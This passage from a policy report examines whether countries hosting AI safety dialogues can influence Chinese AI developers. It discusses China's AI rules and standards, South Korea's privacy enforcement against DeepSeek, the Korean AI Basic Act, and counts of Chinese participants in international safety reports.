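The last step of the route depends on whether companies have to obey the state. China already requires providers of many public AI services to file them with the authorities and carry out a security assessment. By November 2024, companies had filed 252 generative AI products and nearly 2,500 algorithms for synthetic media, according to CAICT. A dialogue in Singapore could not directly impose a test for dangerous capabilities, but if the government added one to the assessment, every developer with a chatbot in China would have to run it.

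So far the binding rules mostly concern other things.

| Instrument | Does it bind developers? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Filing and security assessment under the 2023 rules on generative AI | Yes | Mainly politically sensitive content |
| Rules and standards on labelling AI-generated content | Yes | Telling people what AI made |
| Cybersecurity Law, revised to mention AI | Yes, but the AI passage adds no new duties for developers | General support for AI development and safety |
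| TC260 Framework 2.0, September 2025 | No | Nearly thirty risks, including weapons and loss of control |
| TC260 guidelines on AI emergencies, September 2025 | No | Classifying and responding to incidents |
| AIIA Commitments, December 2024 | No | Voluntary promises by companies |

The judgement on the Cybersecurity Law comes from AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and takes part in international dialogues. Concordia AI saw the revision as part of a strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law.

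Chinese guidance on AI can become binding quickly. TC260 published its first framework in September 2024 and, in January 2025, a draft plan for the standards needed to carry it out. Some standards on labelling AI content were in force within about nine months of that plan. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to make this kind of guidance binding much faster than the United States would.

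Standards for AI agents may come next. TC260 made agent safety one of six priorities for 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The newsletter covers a report that proposed eight standards for agents. The report deals mainly with data leaks and the unauthorised use of tools, but also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. TC260 has since set up an AI safety working group, which could speed up the writing of standards, according to AI Safety in China.

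Open-weight models remain a gap in the rules because the filing duties apply to services for the public, while a downloaded model can run privately in another country. CAICT's 2024 guide acknowledged that a government could easily write rules for open models but would have great trouble enforcing them once the models had spread around the world.

China still had no general AI law in late 2026. On 3 November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, promised faster work on a basic, comprehensive law, together with safety standards covering an AI system's whole life. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the promise and noted that the justice minister had said something similar in the spring. Scholars are already offering drafts, including one from Zhejiang University in October. Three days after the promise, the standing committee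 of China's legislature ended a session in which it passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica but none on AI, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. The committee did ratify the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, one of Beijing's own venues.

### Whether Beijing wants more than a seat abroad

That session fits the common suspicion that Beijing backs safety bodies mainly to have a say in international discussions. Singer and colleagues largely share this suspicion about CnAISDA. They thought the government supported the network mostly because it wanted to take part in global affairs. A body designed for that purpose can attend every meeting and sign every statement without any Chinese company having to do anything.

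TC260 is more likely to have influence within China. It released Framework 2.0 during China's annual cybersecurity week, and the framework's main readers appear to be Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. TC260 thanked Alibaba and Huawei, among other organisations. TC260 and CnAISDA also have personal connections. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which belongs to CnAISDA, wrote a commentary for the regulator's website that welcomed the emphasis on human control as a "major leap". But an overlap in membership does not show that anyone brought the idea from a foreign meeting to the framework's drafters.

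A wish for recognition can also have practical effects, since a country that wants praise for its safety work has to do some. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose contributors include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, gives China some praise. China Daily proudly reported that the report highlighted Framework 2.0 and the promises of 17 Chinese companies. This attention may encourage officials to keep producing such documents, but it may equally lead them to believe that a voluntary framework is enough.

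Economic growth is a more serious obstacle. Sheehan and Singer concluded that China gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, in practice as well as in rhetoric. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around Shanghai's World AI Conference, found that regulators were still mainly concerned with political content. Usefully for a host choosing an agenda, it predicted that proposals about loss of control would make little progress, and described stopping people from using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks as a more promising topic.

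According to the same account, Chinese labs tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research goal of their own. This counts against the direct view, because such a lab has little interest in what its engineers learn in Singapore. It supports the indirect view, because a company that does what the rules require will do more if the rules require more. But the rules depend on officials who have other priorities.

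Some critics doubt that scientists have much effect on those officials. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described a lively academic debate with limited influence on policy, and a regulator that prefers to work through TC260. But Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argued that leading thinkers help to frame Chinese policy even when they don't write it. Both could be right, since a scientist who helps TC260 draft a technical appendix may have much more effect than one who publishes an essay in a journal. Hosts who want influence by this route should therefore choose guests more for the drafting committees they sit on than for their fame.

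The word "safety" can mislead because the Chinese term *anquan* covers both safety and security, including the security of the political system. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned that China's understanding differs fundamentally from the Western one, and that Western researchers have been too quick to see agreement. Under the filing rules, for example, a model can pass a "safety" assessment because it avoids forbidden political subjects. The specific measures in Framework 2.0 are harder to explain as a difference in vocabulary, because a procedure for shutting down a system that has stopped obeying people means much the same in any language.

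The hardest objection to answer is that China has its own reasons to worry about losing control of AI. Chinese scientists raised the issue before Britain hosted any talks on it, and in 2019 Fu Ying led work on principles that called for AI to be controllable. The Communist Party monitors what citizens can read, so it has an obvious interest in AI that obeys. An accident also became more likely to start in China once Chinese companies were building some of the world's most capable models.

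Singer and colleagues accept most of this. They argue that foreign ideas spread in China when they suit its interests, and that foreigners should make it easy for Chinese institutions to adopt them independently. This is plausible, but it limits how much influence a host can claim. If China adopts only ideas it already had reason to want, a meeting can speed up their adoption or improve their form, as Bletchley did for CnAISDA, but it can't make Beijing accept a rule that would hurt Chinese companies.

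The risk-grading standard could provide better evidence. Framework 2.0 proposes to grade systems by how intelligent they are, what people use them for and how widely. The Seoul Commitments instead ask companies to name the level of risk at which they would stop. If TC260's finished standard contained such stopping points, foreign influence would be a reasonable explanation, because TC260's own scheme does not include them.

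## The view that hosting gives no leverage and market rules do

Sceptics think both routes fail because the host has nothing that a company needs. They would rather see middle powers use their existing right to set the terms on which a company may serve people in their country. In 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator used that right against DeepSeek, and the company changed its product within about three months. But that case concerned personal data in a phone app. It is much harder to put the same pressure on a company over a downloadable model that could help someone attack a bank.

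### What a host can withhold

A host can withhold only an invitation. Suppose Singapore dropped Moonshot from its next exchange because the company had released a model without testing it. Moonshot's engineers would miss two days of discussion, but they could read the resulting document online. The company would lose no customers, chips or investors. Singapore might lose more, because other Chinese guests could stay away in sympathy.

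Hosts therefore have a strong reason not to press participants, because a country stays neutral partly by not making demands that one side would resent. If a host publicly criticised a Chinese company for skipping a test, Beijing might well question whether its scientists should keep attending.

Even if a host persuades an engineer, her company may not change. Her managers still have to keep up with rivals that release on schedule and answer to a government that wants Chinese open models to have influence abroad. A research agenda doesn't help her much in persuading them. The Singapore Consensus recommends research topics, so Alibaba could agree with all of it without having to run a test or meet a deadline.

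Some people who want middle powers to do more accept much of this. Duncan Cass-Beggs works on global AI risks at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Trajectory Labs' announcement of a talk he gave in Toronto, *International Coalition on Superintelligence Risks*, says Canada "lacks direct influence" over the developments that may matter most to it, because American and Chinese companies will probably build the most powerful systems.

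### South Korea's case against DeepSeek

DeepSeek launched its chatbot app in South Korea on 15 January 2025. It had no registered representative there, so the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the national privacy regulator, emailed its questions to China. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), DeepSeek replied on 31 January, admitting that it had not taken Korean privacy law into account when it launched worldwide, and withdrew the app from Korean app stores on 15 February at the PIPC's recommendation. People who had already installed the app could still use it, and the website stayed open, although the PIPC's vice chairman advised them to be careful (The Korea Times, 2025).

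The PIPC reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without informing users or getting their consent, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). One of the four, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance called Volcano, also received the prompts users typed into the chatbot. DeepSeek said it used Volcano to fix security weaknesses and improve the app. The PIPC replied that this did not require sending users' prompts.

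The regulator estimated that the transfers might have affected about 1.5 million users, which may be too high. The app had about 50,000 users a day for a month. Multiplying that by 30 days gives roughly 1.5 million, but this counts a person who used the app every day as about thirty users.

The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* lists other failings. The privacy policy was available only in Chinese and English and did not explain how the company would destroy data. It also allowed the company to collect the rhythm of users' typing. DeepSeek told the PIPC that it had written that passage before deciding what to collect, and had never collected such data. The company said it took no data from children under 14, but the app did not check users' ages. Users had no way to keep what they typed out of AI training.

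DeepSeek had fixed many of these problems before the findings came out. It named a Korean representative in February, let users opt out of AI training on 17 March and submitted a Korean privacy policy on 28 March. It also added an age check, and on 10 April it stopped sending prompts to Volcano. The PIPC still wanted it to establish a legal basis for sending data abroad and to have Volcano's copies of the old prompts destroyed. If DeepSeek accepted these recommendations within ten days, they would have the force of a corrective order, and it would have 60 days to report on its progress. If it refused, the PIPC might open a formal investigation (Lee, 2025, *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea*).

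DeepSeek accepted, and the app returned on 28 April. Its new policy still allowed it to send data to three companies in China and one in the United States, but disclosed the transfers and let users refuse them. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*, a PIPC official said that day that the regulator had not yet verified whether the old prompts had been deleted. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*, part of a database of regulation, lists the case as concluded in November 2025.

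Formally, the PIPC never ordered DeepSeek to halt downloads. Nam Seok, who heads its investigations bureau, stressed that the company had done so voluntarily and could decide when to resume. But the PIPC had the power to impose much harsher measures. In January 2025, the month the app launched, it decided a case against the payments company Kakao Pay. It has ordered the destruction of an AI model trained on unlawfully obtained data, which IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* describes as the most striking part of its record. The regulator also checks whether companies do what they promised. In May 2026 it reviewed 222 measures due from 93 companies and public bodies, and found that they had carried out or submitted plans for about 95%, according to MLex's *South Korea privacy regulator says follow-up checks show 95% implementation rate* (2026).

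DeepSeek also wanted to stay in South Korea. Ko Hak-su, the PIPC's chair, told reporters in March 2025 that the company "considers the Korean market important" and would try to comply with domestic laws, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* (2025).

This is much stronger evidence of an effect on a company than anything in the Companion Report. DeepSeek met most of the demand it received, and a comparison with Europe suggests that it would not have done so anyway. European regulators had made a similar objection to its use of people's prompts for training, but Christakis and Raj found in January 2026 that the European version of the service still lacked the opt-out that Koreans had had since the previous March.

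### Why Italy got less

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, moved faster than the PIPC, sending DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that EU data protection law did not apply to it.

The Garante checked and issued an order a day later, Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). It confirmed that the app had gone from the stores, but found that the website still worked and registered users could still log in. It concluded that DeepSeek was serving people in Italy and had to obey EU law. The violations included a privacy policy only in English, storage of data in China without the required safeguards, and the lack of a representative in the EU. The Garante ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people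 in Italy, and warned of fines and criminal penalties if it didn't comply. The ban was still in force a year later.

Other European regulators had mixed results, as Christakis and Raj describe.

| Regulator | What it wanted from DeepSeek | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's PIPC | A list of repairs to the app and privacy policy | DeepSeek made most of them and returned to the app stores after about ten weeks |
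| Italy's Garante | An end to processing data from people in Italy | DeepSeek denied that EU law applied; the ban remained a year later |
| Greece's data protection authority | A representative in the EU | DeepSeek appointed one within a week of the ruling |
| Berlin's data protection commissioner | Removal of the app from German stores, or compliance with EU rules on sending data to China | DeepSeek did not comply |

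The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) then notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content and asked them to decide whether to block it. Both kept it in their stores.

Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek cooperated in Seoul because the PIPC had a reputation for tough enforcement, Korean law made foreign companies easier to hold to account, and the company may have valued South Korea more than any single European country. More charitably, they suggest that DeepSeek, which reportedly had fewer than 200 employees, was hearing from more than a dozen authorities at once and may have dealt with those it could.

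The regulators' demands probably mattered too. The PIPC gave DeepSeek a list of problems to fix and a way to return to the app stores, while the Garante began with a ban. The Greek authority had no more power over DeepSeek than the Garante did, but it asked for one thing that anyone could check and got it within days. A ban can also lead a company to make changes. The Garante blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI changed enough to get the ban lifted within weeks. DeepSeek could have tried the same, but it disputed the Garante's jurisdiction instead.

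### What an order cannot reach

The changes DeepSeek made in Korea, such as translating its privacy policy and adding an age check, were inexpensive and left the model just as capable. Withholding a model's weights could lose the company users worldwide, and it may not accept that loss to keep a market with 50,000 daily users. The Korean case therefore provides little evidence of how DeepSeek would respond to a regulator's order to test a model for dangerous capabilities and delay its release if the results were bad.

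Restricting an app also does not restrict the model behind it. When DeepSeek stopped new downloads of its app in South Korea in February 2025, its weights remained available. The PIPC did not want to stop people from using the models. At the briefing where Ko described DeepSeek's wish to comply, he also said that companies should be encouraged to use open-source models, provided that agencies watched for security problems. None of the changes the PIPC obtained would have hindered the later break-ins at South Korean banks, which were reportedly carried out with a DeepSeek model.

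Christakis and Raj are pessimistic even about privacy. They point out that downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after the release of R1, while regulators were at their most active. They also cite Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share, which was 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia but low in Europe and North America. They argue that a company able to grow so much elsewhere can treat rich Western countries as optional.

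The download figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts copies of the weights, while the privacy cases were about the chatbot service. The market shares are more relevant, although DeepSeek faces little American competition in Belarus or Russia. Still, a regulator can get only as much from a company as access to the regulator's market is worth to that company.

### What South Korea's AI law asks of foreign companies

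A country that wants to influence what a model can do, and not just how an app handles data, needs a law on AI safety. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is such a law, and it applies to foreign companies that serve Korean users. A foreign company with no office in the country has to appoint a local agent if it meets any one of three thresholds, which Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) sets out:

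- total revenue of more than 1 trillion won in the previous year, or about $662 million at the rate used by the US International Trade Administration;
- revenue from AI services of more than 10 billion won, or about $6.6 million;
- an average of more than a million users a day in South Korea in the last three months of the year.

The agent is legally responsible for answering the government's questions and handling safety reports. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticises the thresholds for being so high that they spare all but the largest technology companies. That is true of the user threshold, since DeepSeek had only a twentieth of the required number of users in early 2025. The criticism is less convincing for the AI revenue threshold. Zhipu would be far above it if the threshold counts worldwide sales and most of Zhipu's $105 million in revenue in 2025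 came from AI services. Alibaba and Tencent easily exceed the threshold for total revenue. So the leading Chinese developers could well need an agent if they serve Korean customers directly.

The Act's safety duties, however, apply only to models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers must assess and reduce these models' risks and prepare for accidents. When the law took effect, the South Korean government believed that no existing model anywhere met the criteria, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Models have grown since then, but a threshold based on computing power particularly favors Chinese developers, because they have kept close to the American frontier with far less of it. A Chinese model could therefore be very good at hacking and still fall below the threshold.

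The largest fine is only 30 million won (about $21,000), roughly 0.02% of Zhipu's 2025 revenue. The science ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety, which is much more serious because the company would lose its Korean customers. But a suspension, like the PIPC's action against DeepSeek, leaves downloaded copies running.

The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year for investigations, corrective orders and fines, according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, so the Act will have little force before 2027. IAPP calls the law "largely an empty shell" and expects meaningful oversight to come from outside it. The DeepSeek case fits that prediction, since the PIPC relied on an ordinary privacy law.

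It is less clear whether the other three hosts could make a Chinese developer test a model for dangerous capabilities. Their known responses to DeepSeek relied on powers other than mandatory testing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called using the chatbot a "personal choice" and warned that data would go to China, and the Department for Work and Pensions blocked it for its own staff. Canada's chief information officer recommended that federal departments restrict it, and the agency that runs IT for 43 of them restricted it on mobile devices. These measures protect government data, but they don't specify what DeepSeek could fix to regain the lost users, so they put little pressure on it to change. Singapore's accreditation scheme for AI testers gives companies a commercial incentive but no legal duty.

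Privacy law reaches further. In February 2025 DeepSeek added a section to its privacy policy for users in Britain, the EU and Switzerland. As in South Korea, a Chinese company may have clearer duties about users' personal data than about its model's ability to hack a bank.

### A coalition of middle powers

Countries whose markets are too small to impose expensive conditions alone could impose them together. People from AI policy organisations discussed this in June 2026 at the British High Commission in Ottawa, at an event on the second International AI Safety Report. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes the discussion without naming most of the speakers, because the meeting's rules let reporters publish what people said but not who said it.

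Several participants wanted middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, to create a new authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China. They were encouraged by Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney's speech in Davos earlier that year, which called on middle powers to work together. Bengio, who opened the discussion by video and spoke on the record, said Canada and its allies could keep a key role in making AI safer.

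One policy adviser in the same room thought Carney's speech had led to little. The adviser predicted that if Carney called for a pause in the development of AI capabilities, "nothing would happen", because Canada does not have the right chips. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition, since a group of countries might have them. The United States, by contrast, had stopped the release of an Anthropic model the week before. At the G7 summit that same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that it could lead one.

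Another participant had returned from California with the impression that many people working on frontier models were worried about the pace of development and wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate". This evidence is second-hand, and it concerned only American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Engineers at DeepSeek or Moonshot may feel the same way, but nobody in BetaKit's account claimed to have asked them. An authority that American companies welcomed and Chinese companies ignored would also put the American companies at a disadvantage, because they would have to compete with models that had not been tested.

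South Korea could give a coalition leverage that Canada cannot. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, control roughly 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component of advanced AI chips, according to Chanlett-Avery and Lee of the Asia Society. In principle, a coalition could make access to such parts depend on safety tests. But the same analysts say South Korea relies on Washington for its security and has essential economic ties with Beijing. Using memory chips this way would put both relationships at great risk, and South Korea would no longer look like a neutral place for a meeting.

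A shared market rule would be less dramatic and probably easier to agree on. If South Korea, Britain, Canada and Singapore required the same test before a company could sell an AI service to banks or government departments, a developer could take it once and sell in all four countries. Testing would then cost less per country, and a developer that refused would lose those sales in all four. The rule would still not affect people who download the weights and never buy a service.

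### Whether a country can press and host at once

Defenders of hosting can accept nearly all of this and still think the sceptics have set up a false choice, because one government agency can invite Chinese scientists to a conference while another investigates a Chinese company.

South Korea has come close to doing this. Nine months after it hosted the AI Seoul Summit, its privacy regulator, the PIPC, got DeepSeek to suspend downloads. While questioning DeepSeek, the PIPC also sought the company's cooperation through diplomatic channels and worked with privacy regulators in other countries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek*. Beijing complained about countries politicising technology, but DeepSeek kept talking to the regulator. However, one summit is not the same as a regular scientific exchange. Singapore would also find it harder to keep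 the roles of host and regulator apart, because the IMDA, which provides the secretariat for its exchange, also regulates telecoms and media companies.

The defenders' better argument is that a regulator needs to know what to ask for. The PIPC could move quickly against DeepSeek partly because it had spent about five months in 2024 inspecting six major AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. It expected that experience to make the DeepSeek inspection faster. It also planned to give foreign developers a checklist to use before they launched in South Korea, as The Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* reported. Anyone can check whether a privacy policy exists in Korean, but deciding whether a model is too good at hacking to release requires a test that experts trust and a score that counts as failure.

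Scientific exchanges can help produce such tests, and Chinese participation makes it harder for a company to dismiss the results as an American trick. So a research agenda may eventually lead to legal requirements, but a regulator has to write and enforce them. South Korea's science ministry can already suspend a service, but it lacks a good way to identify dangerous models, so the safety duties in the country's law depend on how much computing power a developer used.

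## Whether company staff take part or only academics

A few employees of Chinese companies take part in scientific dialogues abroad, but most leading developers are not represented. Nobody from a Chinese company contributed to the Singapore Consensus in 2025. Five people did in 2026, but none came from DeepSeek, Zhipu or Moonshot, whose models American or British government testers examined that year. Company leaders, including Zhipu's chief executive, have signed statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a private series of meetings, mostly when it met in China.

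Both hopeful views of hosting depend on who attends. If hosting influences companies directly, the guests should include people who test models or decide when to release them. If it influences companies through the state, guests who help write standards matter more. A meeting of professors with no connection to companies or standards bodies would give the host only access.

### How contributors influence the texts

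The first Singapore exchange took place on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. IMDA organised it with support from the digital ministry, according to IMDA's *SCAI 2025*. A committee of eight experts, including Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, prepared a draft beforehand, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and published research agendas, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. According to *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), every participant received this draft, and the writers revised it several times in response to written comments and discussion. The aim was to record what a varied group of researchers broadly agreed on. The contributors spoke as individuals, not for their employers.

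The second exchange followed much the same procedure, and Singapore AISI again noted that contributors spoke only for themselves. But Chinese institutions played a larger part in the writing. Five of the 14 steering committee members came from mainland China, up from two of eight the year before. One of the three lead writers, Oskar Galeev, works for Concordia AI, which also provided two of the seven secretariat members.

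None of the five Chinese committee members came from a company. American developers had an indirect representative in Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that several of them founded. Chinese developers had no comparable representative on the committee, but any who attended could comment on the draft.

The International AI Safety Report has a more formal procedure (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). More than 30 people write it, and outside specialists read the early drafts. A full draft then goes to a panel of experts nominated by governments, a group of senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. Companies can point out mistakes about their own practices and see the conclusions early, but they can't block conclusions they dislike, because the writers decide which comments to accept.

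A name on one of these lists therefore shows that the person had the chance to read a draft and object to it. That is enough for the first step of influence, encountering the idea, but it is not evidence that the person said much or told colleagues about it afterwards.

### People from mainland China in the four texts

The table counts people by the employer each text gives for them, and includes only employers based in mainland China. For example, it leaves out Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, because he took part in 2025 as chairman of WIZ.AI, a Singapore company.

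| Type of employer | Singapore Consensus 2025 | Singapore Consensus 2026 | International AI Safety Report 2025 | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Universities | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Research institutes | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Concordia AI | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **15** | **22** | **4** | **4** |

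The figures for the safety report include China's nominee to the expert panel, who in 2025 was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The 2026 count includes him on the assumption that he stayed on, since the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 still listed him as a member. The figures leave out companies that reviewed the safety report as organisations, because the reports do not name the employees who did the reviewing.

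The columns add up to 45, but many people appear more than once. Only 32 people from mainland China worked on the four texts. All of those who worked on the safety report also contributed to at least one Singapore text, so Britain and Singapore have mostly been talking to the same people. A Chinese scientist who appears on every list may be very influential, but the extra appearances don't help a company that the scientist never speaks to.

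People from mainland China made up about one in eight of the contributors in Singapore in 2025 and nearly one in five in 2026. The growth came from companies and from CAICT, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, while the number of contributors from Tsinghua fell from eight to three. Only five people from mainland institutions contributed in both years.

### Academics only at the first exchange

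Besides the eight people from Tsinghua, the 2025 contributors came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Eleven of the 15 worked for institutions in CnAISDA, the network that China had presented abroad two months earlier. The Singapore dialogue therefore mainly involved people in Chinese AI who already dealt with foreigners on safety.

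Almost all the companies represented at the first exchange were American. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft had ten contributors between them, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, took part as an adviser to xAI. No Chinese developer had staff there who could report back on the discussions.

A developer could still have heard about the meeting from an academic, because Chinese universities and AI companies overlap a good deal. Zhang Ya-Qin, who helped plan the exchange, is a former president of Baidu. Tang Jie is a professor at Tsinghua and chief scientist of Zhipu. He did not contribute in Singapore, but eight people from his university did, so someone in his position might hear about a proposed safety test from a colleague.

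This overlap means that academics may have a route into a company, but a shared employer is not evidence that two people have talked, especially at a university as large as Tsinghua. Even if Tang heard about the Singapore research priorities from a colleague, he probably didn't need the meeting to learn about them, since anyone could read them online.

### Five company employees at the second exchange

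Bengio and colleagues list the contributors to the second exchange, who include Liu Dapeng of Alibaba, Sunny Yuqing Sun of ByteDance, Yang Xiaofang of Ant Group, Xiao Yajun of Huawei and Tian Tian of RealAI. Ant Group is best known for the payment app Alipay and Huawei for phones and network equipment, though both also train AI models. RealAI sells AI security products.

By this measure Chinese companies had almost caught up with American developers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft together had six contributors in 2026, down from ten. It was no longer accurate to describe the Singapore exchange as a meeting between American companies and Chinese academics, though it had been a year earlier.

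But nobody on the list came from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Tencent or Baidu, six of the best-known Chinese developers. The first three are the most serious absences because they publish the weights of models close to the American frontier.

Alibaba's presence partly makes up for this. Its Qwen models have overtaken Meta's as the family that other developers most often build on, according to data that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face presented in South Korea in July. The number of models derived from Qwen was growing by around 30% a quarter. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the AI safety group FAR.AI, reports Solaiman's suggestion that the spread of a company's models may matter more than reaching the frontier first. If Alibaba removed hazardous material from Qwen's training data, thousands of other models could inherit the change. A host that wants to reduce misuse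 might therefore gain more from inviting one Alibaba engineer in the right role than from inviting staff from several smaller companies.

The list shows who contributed but not who was invited, so it is unclear why the other developers were missing. Singapore may not have invited them. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* describes the guests as "top global AI experts", which suggests the organisers chose people more for their knowledge than for their authority in a company. Or the developers may have declined for fear of the leaks that Guest and Williams described, since a company close to the frontier has more to reveal.

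Size could be another reason. DeepSeek has few people to spare for meetings abroad, while Alibaba and Huawei are far larger. This explanation doesn't work for Tencent and Baidu, which are also large and do business abroad. Both have helped CAICT with its reports on AI safety, so they don't avoid the subject at home.

### What posts they hold

The Singapore lists give employers but not job titles, so for most company contributors it is impossible to tell whether they have any authority over models. An Alibaba employee might run safety tests for Qwen, write technical standards for its cloud business or manage relations with governments. Any of them could comment usefully on a draft, but only the safety tester would be likely to know which tests Qwen had failed, and even the tester might have no say over the release date.

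Tian Tian is an exception, because other records identify him as RealAI's chief executive. He can decide what RealAI does, but its business is helping other companies secure their AI systems, so a change in its policy would affect the release of the leading open-weight models only if their developers were customers.

The two CAICT contributors may be more useful to a host than some of the company staff. One, Hu Naying, chairs a group on AI security governance within the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), the industry body through which 17 Chinese companies made voluntary safety promises in December 2024. A list of signatories in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* includes this post. An official who works on those promises meets the companies regularly, including ones that send nobody to Singapore. The indirect view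 recommends inviting this kind of guest, chosen for a place in a drafting process.

Hu signed a statement at an IDAIS meeting in Shanghai ten months before contributing in Singapore, so the Singapore exchange did not introduce CAICT to international dialogue. It could still have given CAICT something more specific to discuss with the alliance's members, such as the principles in the Companion Report on AI agents.

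Since the first exchange, Singapore's IMDA has backed a follow-up workshop to discuss the research priorities. It drew 38 sign-ups, according to the event page for Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub's *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*. A small workshop like this could suit company engineers better than a conference with more than 100 guests, because they could work through one test in detail. But this one was held in Singapore and aimed to gather "diverse voices", so it was not designed to reach release teams at companies in Beijing or Hangzhou.

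### The International AI Safety Report and its one Chinese company

The International AI Safety Report involved fewer people from mainland China than the Singapore texts did, but some of them had prominent roles. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers for both editions, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI belonged to both writing groups. The British government expects panel members to promote the findings in their own countries, so the role of Zeng Yi, China's nominee, included promoting them in China.

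The secretariat for the 2026 edition was staffed by nine people from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal that Bengio founded, up from eight and two in 2025. The secretariat coordinates the work, while Bengio and the writers control the content.

One Chinese developer, Zhipu, reviewed the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). It was one of 14 industry reviewers thanked in the report, along with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The review put a company that trains powerful models in direct contact with a project that Britain paid for. Zhipu also joined the Seoul Commitments in May 2024, so it took part during a period when it was unusually willing to deal with foreign safety efforts.

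Zhipu, the one Chinese developer in Britain's review process, did not appear among the reviewers in 2026, and no other Chinese company replaced it. The group of industry reviewers had grown to 18 and included two South Korean companies, LG AI Research and Naver, so the organisers did recruit more widely in Asia. A single missing year may not mean that a company has no interest in the subject, since OpenAI was absent in 2025 and joined in 2026.

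Thirty countries nominated panel members for the first edition, including the United States, which sent an official from its Department of Commerce. The second edition had nominees from 29 countries, all but the United States. The British government's notice still named an American nominee in July 2025, so the United States apparently withdrew its support after that. The American companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI still reviewed the 2026 edition.

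In 2026 the Chinese government supported the report but Chinese companies did not take part, whereas American companies took part even though their government did not. A government's support evidently does not ensure that its companies take part, which is a problem for a host that hopes to reach DeepSeek or Moonshot through China's nominee. Zeng can promote the report's findings in China, but Chinese companies may find them easier to ignore because they did not help check what the report says about open-weight models.

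### Company leaders at the International Dialogues on AI Safety

IDAIS attracts more senior people from Chinese companies than either of the government-backed projects. Bengio, Yao, Zhang and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell started the series in October 2023, and the Safe AI Forum, a private organisation, runs it. Each meeting ends with a short statement that participants sign by name. Signing it shows more agreement than appearing on the Singapore list, because signatories endorse a particular text.

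The published lists for the first four meetings give people's posts as well as their names.

| Meeting | Place | Signatories from Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | None |
| March 2024 | Beijing | Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI; Edward Tian, chairman of the software company AsiaInfo |
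| September 2024 | Venice | Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu |
| July 2025 | Shanghai | Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the developer StepFun; Tian Tian of RealAI |

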